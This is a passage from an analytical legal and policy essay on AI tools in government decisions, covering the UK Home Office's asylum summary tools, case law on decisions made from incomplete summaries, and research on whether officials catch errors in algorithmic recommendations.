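Coglianese's comparison is a partial reply. Overworked referees also rely on stock paragraphs, and a claimant may prefer a sound ruling drafted by a machine to a careless one written by a person. That preference is reasonable for many decisions, but it does not settle whether a machine should rule when the purpose of a hearing is to let the claimant persuade someone. If Nevada wanted software to decide whether a worker was telling the truth, the authorisation reading would require its legislature to say so, and probably few legislators would vote for that.

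### The sample claim with and without authority

The statute behind the sample claim gives the power to decide to the head of the agency and has no provision on computers. On the authorisation reading, the agency therefore had no right to leave the refusal to the tool. If the official's click was a formality, the agency should either give its officials enough time to decide or ask the legislature for a provision that allows the tool to decide.

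How far the agency could automate would depend on the country. A clause like the UK's 1998 one would allow a computer to refuse the claim, although the agency would still have to meet the data protection rules on health information. Germany's general rule would exclude full automation because the word "may" gives the agency discretion.

Under a clause like the NDIS one, the agency's chief executive would have to list circumstances in which the answer is always no. A program can detect that a claimant has sent no medical evidence, but it can't as easily detect whether a disability "seriously limits daily life", so those claims should go to an official. The agency might try to list "a score below 30" as a circumstance. Taken literally, this would pass the test of objectivity, since a computer can tell whether a number is below 30. But it would defeat the test's purpose, because the judgement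 would be made in producing the score. A court might well reject it, although the law leaves the chief executive to decide first whether a circumstance is objective enough.

If the agency used such a provision, it would have to tell the claimant in the letter that a program had refused the claim. But the agency could instead let the tool keep recommending refusal and the official keep clicking, and maintain that the tool only assists and needs no authority. To challenge that, the claimant would have to show that the official's click was not a decision, which is the dispute the provision was meant to avoid.

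## Whether summarising a case is part of deciding it

An agency can most easily describe a tool as mere assistance when the tool only summarises, because a summary doesn't propose a result that an official could approve without thinking. But summarising a long document means choosing what to leave out, and if the official reads only the summary, nobody with the power to decide has seen what was left out.

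The UK Home Office uses two generative AI tools of this kind on asylum claims. Its caseworkers have to judge whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution, and a wrong refusal can send someone back to the people they fled.

### What the two tools do

The first tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, gives the caseworker a short summary of the typed transcript of a claimant's main interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. A different official may have conducted the interview, so the caseworker may know the claimant only from documents. The Home Office says the tool became operational on 27 April 2026.

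The second, Asylum Policy Search, works like a chatbot. A caseworker might ask about the risk to gay men in a particular country, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's country notes. Those notes already condense reports from elsewhere, so the caseworker receives a summary of a summary. All asylum decision-makers have had this tool since July 2025.

Both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, drew on ministers' answers and replies to freedom of information requests.

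### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In each pilot, some caseworkers used the tool and others worked without it. The department chose participating units based on availability, and the caseworkers logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
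| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |

The 23-minute saving was 32%, which implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. That is some evidence that most of them were still reading the transcript, but a few could have stopped without changing the average much, and caseworkers reported the times themselves. In its announcement, quoted in EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, the government promised savings of "up to an hour per case". That matches the savings from the two pilots added together, although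 the pilots took place in different units and did not test the tools in combination.

Specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had information missing. Of the users who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in it. Some complained that it did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot simple. For the policy search tool, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and 5%, or about two people, were not.

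The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers "sustained" a similar proportion of the sampled decisions in both groups, which seems to mean that those decisions passed a quality check. The department also made a limited comparison of outcomes. In the summary pilot, it found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic.

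The pilot's groups of 334 and 95 cases were too small to show much about outcomes. If about half of claims succeed, groups of that size have a good chance of revealing a difference in success rates only when it is around 16 percentage points or more. The pilot would probably not have detected a tool that turned one grant in ten into a refusal. It also could not show how faulty summaries affect decisions, because specialists had already removed them.

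The caseworkers the department interviewed did not feel that the summaries had influenced their decisions, or that they could. But according to the Home Office, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department's AI would provide "insightful information that further informs outcomes", which suggests that the information could influence those outcomes.

### Checks since the roll-out

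A week before the summary tool went live, the Home Office gave the pilot's figures in answer to a parliamentary question about error rates. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives newer figures. Between April and July 2026, specialists checked 203 live summaries, and 22% failed a first review. At a second stage, they examined 56 summaries, and 30 failed.

Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of some 70,000 cases, compared with 100% in the pilot. The 70,000 figure may be too high, since the entire queue for a first decision was about 62,000 cases in September 2025. But even with a third as many cases, the share checked would be under 1%.

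The group also contrasts the 22% with the pilot's 9%. Home Office replies quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) show that the live check applies a different test, so the comparison is unsafe. Reviewers in the live check score a summary on whether it omits key facts, but such an omission cannot make it fail. The failure rate therefore gives little idea of how often caseworkers receive summaries that leave out something important.

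Policy search now gets less checking than that. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August Anna Turley, his successor on the subject, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

### The Open Rights Group opinion

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Their central point is that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do not simply index or organise existing text. An index might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 of the transcript as describing torture, which would direct the caseworker to the claimant's own words, whereas a summary replaces those words with others. The Canadian court in *Mehrara* accepted Chinook partly because it did not recharacterise information,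 so that ruling would be of limited help to the Home Office.

The barristers cite research in which language models neglected the middle of long texts, misjudged which details mattered and missed what a speaker implied. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that the risk of misinterpretation grows when the person's first language is not English. The law lecturer Bhavya Johari believes that such errors are built into the technology, because a model produces coherent prose whether or not the testimony was coherent. That is too sweeping a prediction about every future model, but a claimant's hesitations and contradictions can affect whether a caseworker believes the account, and a smooth summary may remove them.

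On the facts the barristers had, caseworkers appeared to be using the tools as an aid, and the barristers did not claim that the Home Office had delegated its decisions. They saw no problem with a caseworker using a summary if the caseworker still properly considered all the source material.

Several of the barristers' objections depend on caseworkers relying on the summaries. If a summary is incomplete, the caseworker may fail to consider relevant evidence, and if it is inaccurate, they may base a refusal on a material error of fact. The barristers also invoke Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment and requires a rigorous assessment of the risk before a state removes anyone. They think that a practice of using error-prone summaries without adequate safeguards would be unlikely to meet that standard.

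The Home Office does not tell claimants that it uses the tools or show them the summaries. The barristers think fairness entitles claimants to be told and to see the summaries, and that the failure to inform them is "likely to be unlawful". This objection would apply even if every summary were perfect and every caseworker read the whole transcript. Data protection law gives people similar rights to information and access. It also requires personal data to be accurate, but the Home Office would breach that duty only if a summary contained an error.

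The remaining grounds concern what the department did before and after it introduced the tools. The barristers argue that the stakes for asylum seekers heighten the *Tameside* duty to inquire, so the department must measure the tools' errors and their effect on decisions. They also could not be satisfied that the department had met its equality duty, because it had not published its equality assessment.

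In reply to an information request, the Home Office said it would not tell claimants about the summary because it is an additional aid and the decision-maker must still review the full transcript. Here, as in its answers to the other objections, the Home Office assumes that caseworkers do review the full transcript. The barristers doubt this, asking how the tool would save any time if caseworkers had to check each summary against the whole transcript. People can plausibly read a long document faster once they know the outline, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher that oriented them, but caseworkers would also save time if they only skimmed the transcript.

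The barristers had found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material. Norris's statement in April that caseworkers must read everything partly answers that criticism. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers still do not have to check the tools' output against the source. Both statements can be true, since a caseworker could read the summary and the transcript without comparing them.

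The department's position had not changed by October. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims" and that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector was aware of concerns about the tools but would not confirm whether an inspection was under consideration. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reported in March that Open Rights Group hoped the opinion would open the way to challenges by claimants, but no court appears to have ruled on either tool yet.

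### When a minister decides from a summary

Judges have considered the legal consequences of a human summary leaving something out. The High Court of Australia decided the leading case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend*, in 1986. A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to its traditional Aboriginal owners, and the law required him to comment on any harm the grant would do to others. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, had an interest in a uranium deposit on the land. The commissioner's report understated the harm to the company because he did not know exactly where the deposit was. The company wrote to the government to correct this, but the minister who finally approved the grant relied on a departmental brief that did not mention the correction.

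The minister lost. The court accepted that ministers cannot read every paper and may rely on their officials' summaries, and that officials may leave out insignificant facts. But it held that a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact, one the law requires the minister to consider, has failed to consider it, even if the minister did not know it was missing.

The English Court of Appeal considered this question in *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005). The government had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy linked to liver damage, and the trade association complained that officials had not told the minister about a leading professor's contrary opinion. The government argued that the law should treat the minister as knowing whatever the officials knew. The *Carltona* principle already treats officials' actions as the minister's, and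 this argument would have extended it to their knowledge. Lord Justice Sedley rejected the argument as "antithetical to good government", since it would allow someone to decide a matter they knew nothing about.

The court still upheld the ban. It held that a minister does not have to know everything relevant, only what is so important that the law does not allow the minister to decide without it. The court found that the professor's opinion did not meet that test.

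### When software leaves something out

Suppose an asylum claimant says on page 31 of the transcript that the police detained her after a demonstration. The summary mentions the demonstration but not the detention, and the caseworker refuses the claim because the authorities have apparently never taken an interest in her. If the caseworker did not read page 31, the reasoning in *Peko-Wallsend* applies with little adjustment, because it depends on what the decision-maker considered, not on who wrote the summary.

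Under *Health Stores*, the Home Office could not argue that it had considered the detention just because the transcript was on its system and the software had processed all of it. The Open Rights Group's barristers likewise argue that it is not enough for a tool to have taken something into account if the decision-maker has not. The claimant's case is also easier to make than the trade association's was, because the immigration rules require caseworkers to consider all the material facts, including those about the claimant. This caseworker would therefore almost certainly have had to know about the detention.

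The Home Office could reply that the minister in *Peko-Wallsend* relied only on a brief, while its caseworkers have the whole transcript and an instruction to read it. That difference matters if they follow the instruction. If this caseworker did not read the transcript, the instruction would not make the refusal lawful, because the caseworker would still not have considered the detention.

An official who leaves a letter out of a brief has judged, perhaps wrongly, that it doesn't matter, and the minister can ask why. A caseworker who asks a summary tool why it left something out can't depend on the answer. This seems a reason to treat a tool's omissions at least as strictly as an official's, since nobody responsible for the case has judged the missing fact unimportant.

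Claimants can normally appeal to a tribunal, which can read the transcript. Johari considers this right useless if neither the claimant nor a lawyer knows that the summary exists. That overstates the problem, because a tribunal can take account of the detention on page 31 without knowing why the caseworker missed it. But asylum appeals are slow, taking nearly 50 weeks on average in 2025.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle to a claim based on *Peko-Wallsend* itself. The mining company could compare the brief with its own letters. An asylum claimant may correct the record of the interview, as Illingworth points out, but cannot see the summary made from it. The claimant could infer from the refusal letter that the caseworker overlooked the detention, but could not show that the summary caused this or that the same thing was happening to others.

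The rule about omissions is also limited because a summary can mislead without leaving anything out. If the summary opened with two inconsistent dates and mentioned the detention in the last line, the caseworker might read the whole account with suspicion. *Peko-Wallsend* would probably not help this claimant, since the caseworker did learn of the detention.

For the British study *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in using or governing AI in public services, mostly about local councils and special educational needs. One participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it had "called out something completely different". The participant thought the person concerned might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read the summary.

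The story is second-hand, and the participant did not explain what the AI got wrong. But it shows how a summary can affect a result without recommending one, because a care plan depends on what people think the assessment contains. The social worker noticed a plainly wrong statement. An omission is harder to notice because nothing on the page looks odd, and a caseworker who did not conduct the interview has no memory of it to compare with the summary.

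The same could happen in the sample claim. The official has eight minutes for a 40-page file, so has to rely partly on the summary. If it leaves out a specialist's finding that the claimant cannot dress or cook without help, the refusal is open to challenge under *Peko-Wallsend*, even if the tool never scored the claim or suggested an answer. Leaving the finding out would have kept it from counting, so in practice the summary would have been part of deciding the claim, although in law the tool would not have made the decision.

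### What would settle the point

In SCHUFA, the CJEU asked whether a bank draws strongly on a score. That question is hard to apply to a summary, because a summary contains no result to follow. Measuring how much a summary influences decisions requires comparing decisions made with and without it.

The Home Office could test this on closed cases, so that no claimant would be at risk. It could assign caseworkers at random to three groups. The first would decide from the transcripts alone, the second from the summaries alone, and the third from both, under the present instruction to read everything. If the third group's decisions matched the first group's, the Home Office could fairly call the summaries an aid. If they were closer to the second group's in cases where the first two groups disagreed, caseworkers would be deciding from the summaries despite their instructions.

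The trial would need to compare the groups case by case, because if the summaries caused ten wrongful refusals and ten wrongful grants, the overall success rate would not change. Caseworkers disagree with one another even without AI, so the department would first have to measure how often they do. If two people who read the same transcripts disagreed in 15 cases out of 100, while a person who read the transcripts and one who read the summaries disagreed in 25, the summaries would account for roughly ten of the disagreements.

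Such a trial would have to be much larger than the pilot. Even detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 45% would take about 1,500 cases in each group. The caseworkers should also get the summaries as the tool produces them, without specialists removing the bad ones first. Since the tool may summarise the same interview differently each time, the trial should include several summaries of each interview. Illingworth reconstructed the unpublished prompt, ran it a hundred times and found that the output changed.

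A trial would show how summaries affect decisions in general, but a claimant needs to know what happened in their own case. The barristers recommend an audit trail that records each step of the decision. If it showed that the caseworker had the transcript open for three minutes, and the claimant could see the summary, a court could apply *Peko-Wallsend* to a tool's summary much as it would to a civil servant's.

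## Whether officials catch the errors of the tools they use

The Home Office's defence of its interview summaries depends on caseworkers noticing bad summaries. Rules that require a human decision usually depend on officials noticing bad scores and recommendations in the same way. Researchers have tested whether people notice such errors, in laboratories, courts and welfare offices, and the results vary a great deal with the setting.

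An official can fail in two ways, by accepting a wrong output or by replacing a correct one. Automation bias leads to the first failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Oversight rules focus less on the second failure, but an official who overrides a tool's correct proposal to pay a claimant does as much harm as one who accepts a wrong refusal.

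### Green's survey and the early evidence

The best-known sceptic is Ben Green of the University of Michigan. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of US risk assessment. The mildest only restricted decisions made solely by machine. Others called for officials to keep the discretion to depart from the output, and the strictest called for meaningful human review.

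Green argued that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Policymakers seldom cited evidence that people could, and when they did mention research, they usually expressed worries about over-reliance. Second, if reviewers cannot catch errors, requiring human review makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame for harm onto junior staff.

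Poland's system for profiling unemployed people is an early example of reviewers who almost never intervened. From 2014 to 2019, job centre staff interviewed each person while a computer scored each answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third of unemployed people were put in the profile that shut them out of most employment programmes, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Clerks could change the result, but the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

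The clerks' own offices did not think the profiles were accurate, although accuracy could explain a figure that low. In the government's evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The low figure may also understate the clerks' influence on the profiles, because they entered the answers and could have steered the result before the computer calculated it.

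Experiments have given less support to the idea that officials defer more to machines than to people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction alongside other information that cast doubt on it. Those who believed an algorithm had made the prediction followed it no more readily than those who believed a human expert had. The researchers also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment, for both kinds of adviser, but not in the third, which involved 1,345 civil servants. They suggested that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

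These results give some support to comparing a tool to a junior's note, since people seem to treat doubtful advice from either in much the same way, though this similarity doesn't make the mistakes any less common.

American judges have done both good and harm by departing from a tool's recommendations. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a tool that Kentucky introduced to reform bail. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities grew. In Virginia, following a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences. Judges systematically departed from it, which avoided some of that harm but also lost some of the tool's benefits.

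Laboratory results are mixed too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a 2019 study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 study, by Green and a colleague, people who received recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but still much worse than the algorithm. So people often ignore good advice, and a law that guards only against blind acceptance does not address that error.

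### Child protection workers with a risk score

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial at a child protection agency in Colorado. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals (reports of suspected abuse or neglect). The agency could investigate only about 30% of referrals, and teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to choose which ones.

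For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. A child with a score of 15 had a 14% chance, and a child with a score of 20 had a 48% chance. The tool calculated the score from past records, most of which the workers could already look up, and did not use the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

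Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a fall from about 166 per 1,000 children to about 132. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a difference that chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. Both results suggest that access to the score helped, but neither is conclusive.

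The workers did not achieve this by following the scores, since they investigated no more children overall and were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. Grimon and Mills explain that this could be sensible because what the caller has just reported often matters more than the family's history, and because the law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. The agency had also already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

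Teams with a score chose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11% when it had one. When teams had a score, the children they decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards. The teams' notes partly explain these differences. With a score available, workers mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often, and used more words that distinguish past from present, such as "new" and "prior". The researchers think that the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for what was different this time. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

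The trial also provides rare evidence on whether people were right to disagree with a tool. Teams decided not to investigate some children who had the top score of 20. When teams had not seen the score, these children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had seen it, the harm was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. The teams that knowingly went against a high score had mostly picked children who were not in unusual danger, although the comparison involves small numbers.

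The score seems to have reduced the workers' own biases. Without it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap largely closed. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of that change is very uncertain. Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule of investigating the highest scorers would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did, with no sign of a matching benefit. They conclude that the workers and the tool did better together than either would have alone, but their estimate of harm to children under the combination is not statistically distinguishable from their most favourable estimate for the tool alone.

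The conditions in Colorado were unusually good for catching errors. Workers knew what the tool left out, had information it lacked, and heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score. The agency had also trained them with examples of when a high score should not lead to an investigation. A ten-minute discussion among five people also takes 50 minutes of staff time, about six times what the official in the sample claim has. That official has no separate information with which to catch a mistake, because the tool has already processed the whole file.

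### Judges who override bail recommendations

Bail judges also have information that their tools lack, but most of them do not use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied pretrial release decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges often detain defendants it recommends releasing and release defendants it recommends detaining.

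Comparing judges by how many of the people they released got into trouble would be unfair, because a lenient judge will have more such cases than a strict one of equal skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest. Some of the algorithm's 80 had stayed in jail, so nobody could know how they would have behaved if released. Because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

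Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides of an algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining tenth did better. The study reports the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. *Man and machine* notes that the sample contained only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people.

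The better judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. They detained more low-risk people, and misconduct did not fall.

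This is strong evidence against assuming that an override corrects an error. It doesn't show that machines should decide other kinds of cases, because bail decisions are unusually easy to measure. The law requires these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the researchers could observe whether misconduct happened. By contrast, no later event shows whether an official was right to refuse someone disability support.

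Blame also affects how officials treat a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%, possibly because a judge who follows the tool has less to fear if the defendant reoffends. Blame can also push judges towards severity. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the tool more often under scrutiny had not made their decisions more accurate.

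The official in the sample claim has a similar incentive to follow the tool's recommendation and refuse payment. If the official pays anyway and the payment turns out to be wrong, they will have to justify it, whereas if they refuse, they can point to the recommendation.

### Why the override rate proves so little

To find out whether human review is real, agencies and researchers often begin by counting how often officials override their tools. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) used such counts, where documents contained them, to judge whether human oversight was merely nominal in six US state and county systems. The worst was Michigan's MiDAS, an unemployment benefit fraud detection system that labelled people as fraudsters with no human involvement and falsely accused roughly 40,000. Ending that took nine years of litigation and legislation,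 and a US$20 million settlement.

A child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, related to the Colorado one, was at the other end. Workers there see the score before anyone decides, and published figures show how often they depart from it. It was the only one of the six systems for which such figures confirmed that people had a real role in decisions. Dedyaev concludes that Green is right about people who review a finished output, but not about people who use a score as one input to their own decision. This conclusion fits the Colorado trial, but it comes from one researcher's coding of documents, which could not show whether workers decided well when they departed from the score.

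An override rate of zero over thousands of cases is a clear warning, but a rate above zero is much harder to interpret. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Two officials each review all 1,000 and override 30. Official A reads the files, and 24 of the 30 overrides correct errors. Official B picks 30 cases at random. Since one case in ten is wrong, B can expect to correct about three errors and make about 27 correct results wrong.

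| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Tool's errors corrected | 24 | about 3 |
| Correct results spoiled | 6 | about 27 |
| Cases wrong at the end | 82 | about 124 |

A manager who sees only the 3% override rate can't tell these officials apart. Official B leaves more cases wrong than the 100 that would have been wrong with no reviewer. Raising the override rate would not help either. If B overrode 100 cases at random to meet a 10% target, about 180 cases would end up wrong.

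In yes-or-no cases, overrides improve the results only if more than half of them correct an error. Official A's overrides do so 80% of the time, and B's about 10%. But even A misses 76 of the tool's 100 errors. To detect this, an agency would have to re-examine a sample of the 970 cases A left unchanged, as well as the overrides.

The bail study suggests that real offices contain both kinds of official. Angelova and colleagues found that skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The researchers could distinguish the two groups only by examining what happened after the decisions.

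### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Risk scores are an older tool, and agencies increasingly give their staff language models that answer questions in plain sentences. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles handle such advice. The caseworkers help people apply for food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy food, but do not decide claims.

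Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and fixed how many were wrong, so the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others. The results remain useful as the technology improves because they show how people respond to a given level of accuracy.

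The unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot of any quality averaged 70%, and those with one that was at least 96% accurate averaged 76%. These are large gains for people who must advise on a dozen or more programmes.

The caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, though. On the 35 questions where at least some people saw a wrong suggestion, seeing one lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from a base of 38%. The harm was greatest on easy questions. About three-quarters of unaided caseworkers got those right, and a wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact figure is unreliable, but many people seem to have given up answers they would have reached on their own.

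They also rejected good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, though copying every suggestion would have given them 100%. They said they followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, and this hardly varied with its quality. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy. In that respect most of them were closer to Official B than to Official A.

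Government officials who decide food stamp claims may do better, since they have more training in that programme and cover fewer others. But the researchers based the questions partly on mistakes such officials had made in real cases. The experiment also left out some ordinary difficulties of using a chatbot, such as having to phrase the question. In other respects it was harder than office work, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up and the chatbot cited no sources. An official who can click through to the regulation could catch the error by checking it, given enough time. The caseworkers spent about 37 seconds on a typical question with a suggestion and 38 without one, so they do not seem to have spent extra time checking.

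A very accurate tool is harder to review in one way. If a chatbot is right in 99 of 100 cases, a reviewer who disagrees with it in five of them will be wrong in at least four. Reviewing such a tool helps only if the reviewer disagrees rarely and for a good reason.

### When there is no time to check

Even officials who could catch an error need time to look for it. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas blamed cuts to staff and contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, a customs official at the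 same event, argued for keeping humans in the loop.

Rojas works in IT security, and nothing in the report suggests that the department planned to remove people from decisions about benefits. But the shortage Rojas described also affects those decisions, and human review can disappear without an agency announcing it.

In the sample claim, the official has 480 minutes for 60 files. Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes and clicking "accept" takes one. The official can then review 22 files properly and must accept the other 38 unread. If the agency loses a quarter of its staff and the work stays the same, each remaining official has 80 files and can review 21 properly, leaving 59 to accept unread. The share of claimants who get a proper review drops from 37% to 26%, although every refusal still carries an official's name and no rule has changed.

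Overriding a tool usually takes longer than agreeing with it, because the official has to write reasons and perhaps persuade a supervisor. An override may also use up something scarce, such as a place in a housing programme. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a period and uses one only if the benefit exceeds the value of saving it for later. Suppose two cases and one override remain, and an override would help in half of all cases, by an average of 10 points in those cases. Saving the override is then worth half of 10, or 5 points, so the caseworker should use it today only for a benefit of more than 5. A person whom an override would help by 4 points gets the standard result, even though the caseworker knows it is wrong.

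In the model, if every benefit doubles, the value of waiting doubles too, so the caseworker overrides exactly as often as before. A tool's mistakes could therefore become twice as harmful, and someone monitoring override rates would see no change.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. They inferred a standard rule from past assignments and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers made more overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it, and fewer when it was congested. Override rates also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. A household's chance of an exception therefore depended partly on when it arrived, but the calendar pattern doesn't prove that caseworkers were rationing their overrides,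 because staff rotas and intake schedules could also explain it.

AI could ease the shortage by saving time, but only if officials are allowed to spend that time on checking. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public sector workers in several countries, suggests that rising expectations may be absorbing the gains, and recommends that employers track workload and wellbeing as well as output. If a tool saves 23 minutes per case and the agency responds by assigning more cases, officials will check the tool's work under as much pressure as before, or more. The survey also found that frontline workers use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules that govern it.

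### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green would keep human oversight and still allow algorithms, but an agency would have to justify an algorithm in two stages before using it. First, the agency would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, it would publish the explanation, and could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed it and a democratic process had approved it. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or cannot be trusted would fail at the first stage, whoever supervised it.

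The experiments show that the evidence Green asks for can be gathered. An agency could plant known errors in the tool's output for closed cases and have its regular officials review those cases at their normal pace. It would then count how many errors they caught and how many correct results they changed to wrong ones. If officials caught half of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

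Dedyaev's findings suggest the objection that Green's doubts apply to one arrangement, in which a person checks a finished result. The Colorado trial supports this objection. If an agency can design the work so that people add information the tool lacks, general pessimism about oversight may deter it from using a system that would protect children. Green could accept this, since his rule requires only evidence and the Colorado agency now has some. But that evidence came from using the tool on real families for 17 months. An agency couldn't run such a trial if it first had to prove that people supervise the algorithm well, so the rule would need an exception for limited experiments with close monitoring.

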